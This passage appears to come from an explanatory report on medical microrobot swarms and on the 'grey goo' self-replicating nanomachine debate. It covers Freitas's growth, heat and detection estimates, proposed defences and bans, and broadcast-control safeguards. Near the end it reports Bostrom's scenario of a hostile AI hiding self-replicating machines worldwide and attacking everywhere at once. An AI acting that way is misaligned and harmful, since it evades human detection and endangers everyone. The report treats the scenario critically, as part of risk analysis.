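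*Acoustic signaling enables collective perception and control in active matter systems* (Ziepke, Maryshev and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of work that a journal published in 2025, describes a simulated swarm of microscopic units, each with a sound emitter and a detector. Each unit adjusts the pitch of its sound in response to the others and moves towards the strongest signal. The units formed stable structures and responded to objects that reflected sound and to sounds from outside. The same researchers had earlier modelled units that signal with chemicals, as some amoebae do. Berard, who wrote about the chemical model for Penn State, says that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of intelligent microrobots, inspired it.

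Nobody has built the sound swarm at this scale. Its units would need power to emit sound as well as to move, and the Penn and Michigan robot already spends most of its power on swimming. If every unit follows the rule and moves towards the strongest signal, one faulty or hostile unit that is much louder than the rest might also draw the others to the wrong place.

### Particles that a magnet turns into a swarm

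Most microscopic swarms in medical research consist of particles with no electronics. The particles are scattered in a liquid until an operator applies a rotating magnetic field. They then attract one another and form spinning chains, which gather into a dense cluster. The operator can steer the cluster or spread it out by moving the magnet or tilting the field.

The particles do not sense their surroundings or exchange messages, so they are not a swarm in the strict sense. The controller is outside the body, and turning off the field stops the propulsion immediately. But because one field acts on all the particles, an operator can't easily send them in different directions. Turning off the field while the particles are in a blood vessel may release them into the bloodstream.

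In *Rapid Blood Clot Removal via Remote Delamination and Magnetization of Clot Debris*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such a swarm in a living pig. They coated iron oxide particles, 300 to 400 nanometres across, with a drug that dissolves clots. They released the particles from a catheter, a thin tube, into a vein in the pig's abdomen and steered them to a clot with a magnet on a robotic arm. The drug loosened the clot from the wall of the vein while particles stuck to the clot and made it magnetic. The magnet then pulled the clot back to the catheter, which sucked it out. The piece they recovered was about 5 millimetres long and 2 millimetres wide.

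The team saw no obvious particles left in the vein, but it measured the recovery rate only in an artificial vessel, where it retrieved about 91 per cent of the particles. A one-milligram dose would contain several billion particles of this size, so the missing 9 per cent would be hundreds of millions.

The experiment also avoided two of the main difficulties. The researchers had surgically exposed the vein so they could see what they were doing, and they acknowledge that patients would need some form of medical imaging. They have not yet tested the method in an artery with fast-flowing blood, which they say can flow at 20 centimetres a second in the brain.

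In a later experiment, reported in *Photothermal Amplification via Nanorobotic Swarming Dynamics*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) drove similar particles through a tube of pig blood. More than 80 per cent got 5 centimetres upstream when the blood flowed at 4.3 centimetres a second, but none did at 9.8. The clot researchers propose slowing the blood by inflating a small balloon, which cut the flow in a vessel of a human placenta from 18.2 centimetres a second to 0.56.

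The 2026 team also tested its swarm in a rat's bladder, where there is no such current. The team steered the swarm along the bladder wall and back, tracking it with ultrasound, and then heated it with a laser. The gathered particles reached 42.3°C, just above the 42°C that the treatment needs, while scattered ones reached only 37.8°C. The swarm killed cancer cells in a dish, but in the rat the team measured only movement and heat.

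Ultrasound, which worked in the bladder, is not always enough. *CD5+ dendritic cell robots mediated in situ immunocyte activation* used an injected dye to make a mouse's tissue more transparent, so that robots made from immune cells could be seen inside it. The review *Biomedical active matter* (2026) warns that the abilities of microscopic swarms "often break down in realistic environments".

One of the magnetic devices closest to use in patients is a single dissolving capsule that carries a drug, not a swarm. Landers, Hertle and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies*. According to *Magnetic nanorobots in oncology*, magnets can pull the capsule against a flow of 21 centimetres a second. The University of Würzburg, which worked on the capsule, says the next goal is to begin trials in people.

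### Frog cells that gather more frog cells

Xenobots are clusters of living cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that the clusters could make more clusters like themselves. The researchers placed the clusters in a dish with loose frog stem cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new clusters that could also swim. The new clusters could repeat the process if given more loose cells, but it died out after a few rounds because the offspring tended to be too small to gather large enough piles.

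The researchers supplied the most complicated part, the living cells, and kept them in suitable conditions. The clusters only gathered the cells, which then formed new clusters through their own biology. The process would stop at once without a fresh supply of loose frog cells, and neither a pond nor a human body contains these. It is more like the robots that took in ready-made bars than the hypothetical machines that would copy themselves from raw material.

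Researchers who worked on xenobots describe them differently. In Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*, Kriegman calls them "self-replicating", while Douglas Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" because it is not a technical term. *Mind the matter* treats them as an early hint that people could build robots from living material, with limited uses at first.

### DNA boxes with molecular locks

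DNA nanorobots are more like traps or locked boxes than vehicles. In 2012, Shawn Douglas, Ido Bachelet and George Church described a barrel of folded DNA, about 45 nanometres long, with antibody fragments inside. Two DNA locks held it shut, and it opened only when both locks bound to the right molecules on the surface of a cell. In 2018, another team injected mice with DNA tubes containing a clotting protein. The tubes opened when they bound to a molecule found on the blood vessels of tumours, and the protein blocked those vessels.

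These DNA devices have no motor and drift with the blood. They also have no receiver, so a doctor cannot send them a stop command. Their safety depends on their trigger being rare in healthy tissue and on the body breaking down the DNA in time.

### Poisoning, blockages and lost robots

Toxicity depends largely on the material. *Structural Evolution of Biomedical Microrobots*, a review, reports that corroding nickel parts can release ions that kill cells, and that robots fuelled by hydrogen peroxide are too damaging to use in patients. Iron oxide has given more reassuring results. In the clot study, Wang and colleagues injected rats with up to half a milligram of particles, and blood tests a week later were normal. They describe this as safety over "an extended period", but a week is too short to detect slow damage, and blood tests can miss harm to an organ. *Image-Guided Magnetic Microrobots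 for Microplastic Capture and Biofilm Removal* reports even shorter tests, with human cells checked after only 24 and 48 hours, and lists this as a limitation.

Researchers have deliberately used swarms to block blood vessels. *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots* describes magnetic swarms that closed off chosen vessels in pigs' kidneys, a technique that could stop bleeding or cut off a tumour's blood supply. A swarm that clumped together in the wrong vessel could cause a stroke. How often this would happen by accident is unknown.

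Doctors may also be unable to recover robots that scatter. *Deployment and clearance of microrobots for localized therapy* explains that catheters work best in easily reached places and may be of little use when robots are spread out, deep in tissue or hard to see. The kidneys can generally remove only tiny fragments, not whole robots. Winfield and colleagues' proposed "stop and clear" signal would have to both stop the robots and remove them, but switching off a magnetic field only stops them. Losses may also be more common than published results suggest. *Autonomous Microrobots for Spatiotemporally Active Therapeutic Delivery and Controlled Release* says researchers don't report enough about robots that lose propulsion, drift off course or build up in the wrong place.

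Much less is known about what would happen to robots lost in the environment. Hanson and colleagues found their light-powered robots could last for more than a year in liquid and still work after drying out. They present this durability as an advantage, which it is in a laboratory, but it also means a lost robot could stay intact for a long time. Their tests do not show whether such robots would build up in rivers or harm animals that swallowed them. A million of the Penn and Michigan chips would weigh only about 8 grams, so the danger would probably depend more on where they collected than on their total weight.

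## Self-replicating nanomachines and the grey goo calculation

The xenobots could multiply only while researchers kept supplying loose frog cells. A machine that made working copies of itself from ordinary materials would not need such a supply. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines of this kind might multiply faster than people could destroy them. The scenario became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine, and scientists have disagreed about whether anyone could.

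Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that crowded out real ones with inedible leaves, and tough "bacteria" that could digest almost anything, drift like pollen and reduce all living things to dust within days. The name "grey goo" was meant to suggest that something could displace life by multiplying faster, even if it had no value itself. The machines would not have to be grey or gooey. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson had raised a similar concern in a 1972 lecture.

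### From one machine to a tonne in 17 hours

Drexler's replicator has a robotic arm that puts molecules in place, a simple computer, a tape that carries the instructions and a device that reads the tape. He estimated that it would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the machine places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly as fast as some bacteria divide.

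Drexler wanted machines that could copy themselves because one arm working alone would be too slow to make anything large. Placing a million atoms a second, it would take more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon. In ten hours, one replicator would make 36 copies if the copies could not copy themselves, but there would be more than 68 billion if they could.

The total mass after n doublings is the starting mass multiplied by 2ⁿ. Suppose the first replicator weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, as much as a cube of water a micrometre across. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times heavier, and 2⁶⁰ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, so it takes about 60 doublings to reach a tonne. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, this would take 60,000 seconds, or just under 17 hours. All the copies together would weigh only about 0.07 grams after ten hours, and half of the tonne would appear in the last 17 minutes.

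### What the calculation assumes

These figures hold only if nothing limits the growth, which requires all of the following:

- Every machine always has enough energy and the right mixture of raw materials within reach.
- Every copy works, starts copying at once and never breaks down.
- The instructions pass from copy to copy without serious errors.
- Waste heat escapes, and the machines do not get in one another's way.
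- Weather, living things and people destroy none of them.

Occasional breakdowns would slow growth only slightly. If a tenth of the machines failed in every cycle, the population would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2, and reaching a tonne would take about 20 hours instead of 17. Growth would stop only if at least half failed each cycle.

Crowding would make far more difference. Suppose the machines form a solid ball and only those on the surface can reach raw materials. The ball then gains one micrometre-thick layer every 1,000 seconds. A tonne of machines as dense as water would make a ball 62 centimetres in radius, or 620,000 layers, which would take almost 20 years to grow. The machines must therefore spread out as fast as they multiply if they are to keep doubling.

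### Energy, materials and distance

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made a first attempt to calculate the limits on ecophagy by self-replicating nanomachines for the whole planet. By "ecophagy" he means the consumption of the living environment. The programmer Hal Finney had several concerns about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

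Freitas estimates that the simplest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Living things on Earth contain a total of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. If nothing slowed the machines, the descendants of a single one could use it all in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. This assumes that each part of a new machine starts work before the rest is finished. If machines had to be complete before they could copy themselves, this would take 109 doublings, or about three hours.

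The machines' best source of energy would be living matter. On land, it holds about 100 million joules per square metre, at least ten times what sunlight provides in an eight-hour day. Rock contains very little usable energy, so Freitas is less worried about machines that consume the ground. He also notes that diamond-like parts hold more energy than the living matter they would be made from. The machines might therefore run out of fuel before they used all the carbon.

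Raw materials could slow them further. In the designs Freitas examined, sulphur makes up roughly 4 to 8 per cent of the weight, compared with 0.2 per cent of a human body. Collecting enough of it would make copying take 19 to 41 times as long. At the slower end of that range, making the tonne in the earlier example would take 28 days instead of 17 hours. A designer might find a way to use less sulphur, so the shortage limits these designs rather than replicators in general.

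Machines released in one place and carried by the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world. If they were released from 10,000 evenly spaced points, they would need only six hours. An accident at a single laboratory would therefore spread much more slowly than a planned attack from many places.

### Why fast replicators are easier to detect

Building anything releases heat, and Freitas considers this a tighter limit than the others. He assumes that each kilogram of new replicators releases 100 megajoules, which was Drexler's estimate for designs that do not put efficiency first. The heat given off each second is then

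power = mass of replicators × 100 megajoules per kilogram ÷ copying time.

A tonne of replicators that doubled every 1,000 seconds would give off 100 megawatts, as much as a small power station. If the same tonne doubled only once a year, it would give off about 3 kilowatts, as much as an electric kettle.

In Freitas's simplified model, replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would have raised the Earth's average temperature from about 8°C to 27°C by the time they weighed only 0.001 per cent as much as all living things. To avoid heating the planet further, they would have to take twice as long over each doubling as over the one before. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months. If they kept copying themselves at full speed instead, they would eventually boil the water around them and burn the plants they were consuming.

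In his best-known calculation, Freitas estimates that replicators that warm the Earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months to consume all living matter. He treats 4°C as roughly the smallest change that climate monitoring would detect immediately.

That is probably too long, judging by other numbers in the same paper. The calculation implies that the replicators release about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas estimates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³. At 4°C of warming, the planet would lose an extra 10²³ joules to space in about four months. People would still have some warning, but much less than the paper suggests.

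The limit also depends on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler thought that a nearly reversible process might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. At that rate, the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that could release so little, and pointed out that living things use about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon they take up.

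Slow replicators would be harder to notice because they would give off little heat. They would also have to outpace regrowth, which Freitas estimates would mean consuming between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year. People would have years to find them, but would need to test soil, water and air instead of waiting for a rise in temperature.

### Replicators that start on something else

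A population could also grow on non-living material before it attacked living things. Freitas considers three places where this might happen.

| Where they grow | Materials and energy | How fast or how large | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the seabed | Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide | Detectable at about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon supply | Water near the seabed warms by 1°C |
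| In the air | Carbon dioxide and sunlight | Two days to block out the sun | Sunlight dims by 1 per cent |
| On rock and soil | Minerals and sunlight | 2.6 years to weigh as much as all living things | Unusual particles in soil samples |

Freitas concludes that careful monitoring could detect all of these early, but in the airborne case only three and a half hours would pass between the first measurable dimming of the sun and complete darkness. He hopes dust monitors would raise the alarm much sooner, but they would have to distinguish replicators from ordinary dust. The two-day estimate is a worst case because it ignores the time the machines would need to spread around the world. The machines would also have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas thinks would be very difficult.

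### Defences and bans

Freitas proposes to fight replicators with nanorobots that cannot copy themselves, which people would make and store in advance. Nobody knows how to build such robots. Against airborne replicators, workers would launch 88 kilograms of them from each of a million sites, or 88,000 tonnes in total. The robots would spread a fine net over the whole Earth and sweep the atmosphere in about a day.

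He also gives a rule for how many defenders it would take to stop the growth. The mass of the defenders divided by the mass of the replicators must be at least the time a defender takes to destroy one replicator divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If a defender needs 100 seconds to destroy a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, one tonne of defenders could keep ten tonnes of replicators from increasing. If the defenders destroyed 99.9 per cent of the replicators and then stopped, the remaining replicators would be back to their former number after ten doublings, in less than three hours.

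Freitas thinks replicators of this kind are highly unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design. He still recommends an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage for materials and copy themselves, though not on computer simulations or experiments with living organisms. He also recommends continuous satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained heat and a long-term research programme on defences, with regular sampling of land, sea and air to follow as the technology develops.

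In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity "relinquish" several emerging technologies, including nanotechnology (Hughes, 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*). He also thought that a worldwide shield of defensive nanorobots would itself be too dangerous to use. The campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions had been settled.

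Freitas and Merkle reply that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on the whole field. It is weaker against the narrow moratorium Freitas had proposed four years earlier, which would allow simulations and research on defences to continue.

### Could anyone build one?

All these calculations assume that the machines would work. The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, an American chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In September 2001, *Scientific American* published an article by Smalley alongside Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*.

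Smalley raised two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide several neighbouring atoms at once, in a space about a nanometre across. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too big for enough of them to fit. An atom might also stick to the finger holding it and fail to come off in the right place.

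In an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Drexler answered that his machines would have no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do in living cells. His best argument was that cells already contain molecular machines that build more molecular machines, so such machines are physically possible.

Smalley's best reply used the same example. Enzymes guide reactions closely, but they do so in water, and they make the materials of living things, not steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines worked like enzymes, they would have similar limits. If they worked without water and built with diamond, he would have to explain what guided the reactions, because pushing two molecules together does not ensure that they join as intended. Cells therefore show that self-replication is possible on this scale,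 but not that anyone could make self-replicating machines as tough, fast and all-consuming as those in the grey goo scenario.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in Britain took a similar view in their July 2004 report on nanotechnology. They had found no evidence in peer-reviewed research that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and little interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. These findings are a good reason for regulators to deal first with products that already exist, though they do not prove that the machines are impossible. The two academies were more concerned about loose nanoparticles, whose effects on health were poorly understood.

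Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, claims the exchange showed that Smalley had refuted only "absurd ideas from the popular press". He also welcomes a 2006 review by the US National Research Council as an informed judgement after 20 years. But the passage he quotes gives him only limited support, because it says the machines' speed, error rate and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The review called for experiments. The same caution applies to Freitas's limits, because he took the arms' speed and heat output from Drexler's work.

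### Factories instead of free-living replicators

By 2004, Drexler no longer thought that manufacturing needed tiny self-replicating machines. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, set out the alternative in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper which the Foresight Institute announced in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler summarises the paper's message as that systems without self-replication are simpler and more efficient. He also complains that fear of grey goo has distracted people from more serious issues.

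The alternative is a nanofactory, a box of tiny machines fixed in place, each doing one step of the work, as on an assembly line. No single part could copy itself. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-making organisation, Drexler was still describing arrays of nanoscale devices that guide reactive molecules. Nobody has built such a factory.

Production could still grow exponentially, because one nanofactory could make another. Drexler expects a 10-kilogram factory to produce its own weight in hours or less. If each factory took ten hours to make another, one could become more than 1,000 in just over four days. But people would have to supply each new factory with purified chemicals, electricity and instructions, so they could stop the growth by not connecting the next one. A nanofactory could not move around or use raw materials from nature, and Phoenix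 and Drexler see no way for it to evolve through small random changes.

Other imagined swarms would not need to replicate either. In the 1990s, J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, proposed "utility fog", a cloud of microscopic robots that would link arms to form solid objects and let go to flow like a fluid. The fog would resemble the gear-rimmed discs that can stiffen and soften, but with much smaller robots. Factories could make the robots, so they would not need equipment for copying themselves, and without it the fog could not multiply. A faulty command could still make a chair dissolve while someone was sitting in it.

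Phoenix and Drexler conclude that governments can and should ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator, since industry would lose nothing useful. They do not claim that replicators are impossible, and the publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), calls them "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". Phoenix and Drexler worry more about ordinary weapons, which would be easier to build than grey goo and which armies have more reason to pay for. Kallenborn's argument about mass casualties depends on huge numbers of drones, which a nanofactory might supply, although the drones could not copy themselves.

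*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* objects that safeguards in factories don't remove the threat of grey goo, and calls for a nanotechnology "immune system" that could detect even small numbers of replicators. It argues that this system might itself need to replicate to keep up. If so, a complete ban on self-replication would also rule out the defence. Freitas avoids this problem by having people make the defensive robots in advance, but this works only if there are enough robots and they can recognise the attackers.

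The philosopher Nick Bostrom also describes deliberate misuse in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one scenario, a hostile AI far more capable than people spreads self-replicating machines too thinly across the world for anyone to notice, then has them attack everywhere at once. Spreading them out first would avoid the delay that Freitas calculated for a single starting point, and a thin population would give off little heat. But the scenario assumes that the machines can be built. If their performance cannot be predicted with confidence, even a brilliant designer might need a long series of experiments, which people might notice.

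### Machines that cannot work without a signal

Engineers could also design a replicator that cannot copy itself without help. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, the machines do not store a complete set of instructions. An outside transmitter sends them each step, and sometimes their power as well, so they stop if it stops transmitting.

Machines under broadcast control therefore need a new signal for every step, whereas grey goo would need no signal and would have no receiver through which an operator could stop it.

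Freitas and Merkle give the example of robotic arms on two facing surfaces, which build more arms until they cover both. The number of arms doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. An outside computer coordinates every movement, and people supply the power and ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle call this reliance on outside supplies the "vitamin architecture" because the machines, like a body that needs vitamins, cannot make everything they need. Operators could stop the growth by withholding the instructions, power or parts.

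Another of Drexler's designs has only the second kind of protection. It carries its own instructions but can copy itself only in a bath of special chemicals. Freitas and Merkle write that one such machine could become trillions in just over ten hours, and then the chemicals would run out. If nature contained these chemicals or a substitute, the machines might keep copying themselves outside the bath.

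Under broadcast control, an intruder with a transmitter could send harmful instructions, and an operator could send them by mistake. Every machine in range would follow them, so a single bad message would cause a common-mode failure. Secret keys could keep intruders out, but each machine would need room to store one, and a shared key would have the same weakness as the smart lamps' key.

A skilled builder could also give a machine enough memory to store the whole program and repeat it without a signal, or design a replicator that never depended on a transmitter. A broadcast-controlled machine is unlikely to start working without a signal by chance, because it would need the memory, the program and a way to read it, as well as a source of parts and power. Broadcast control can therefore make accidents very unlikely, but only in machines whose builders include it.
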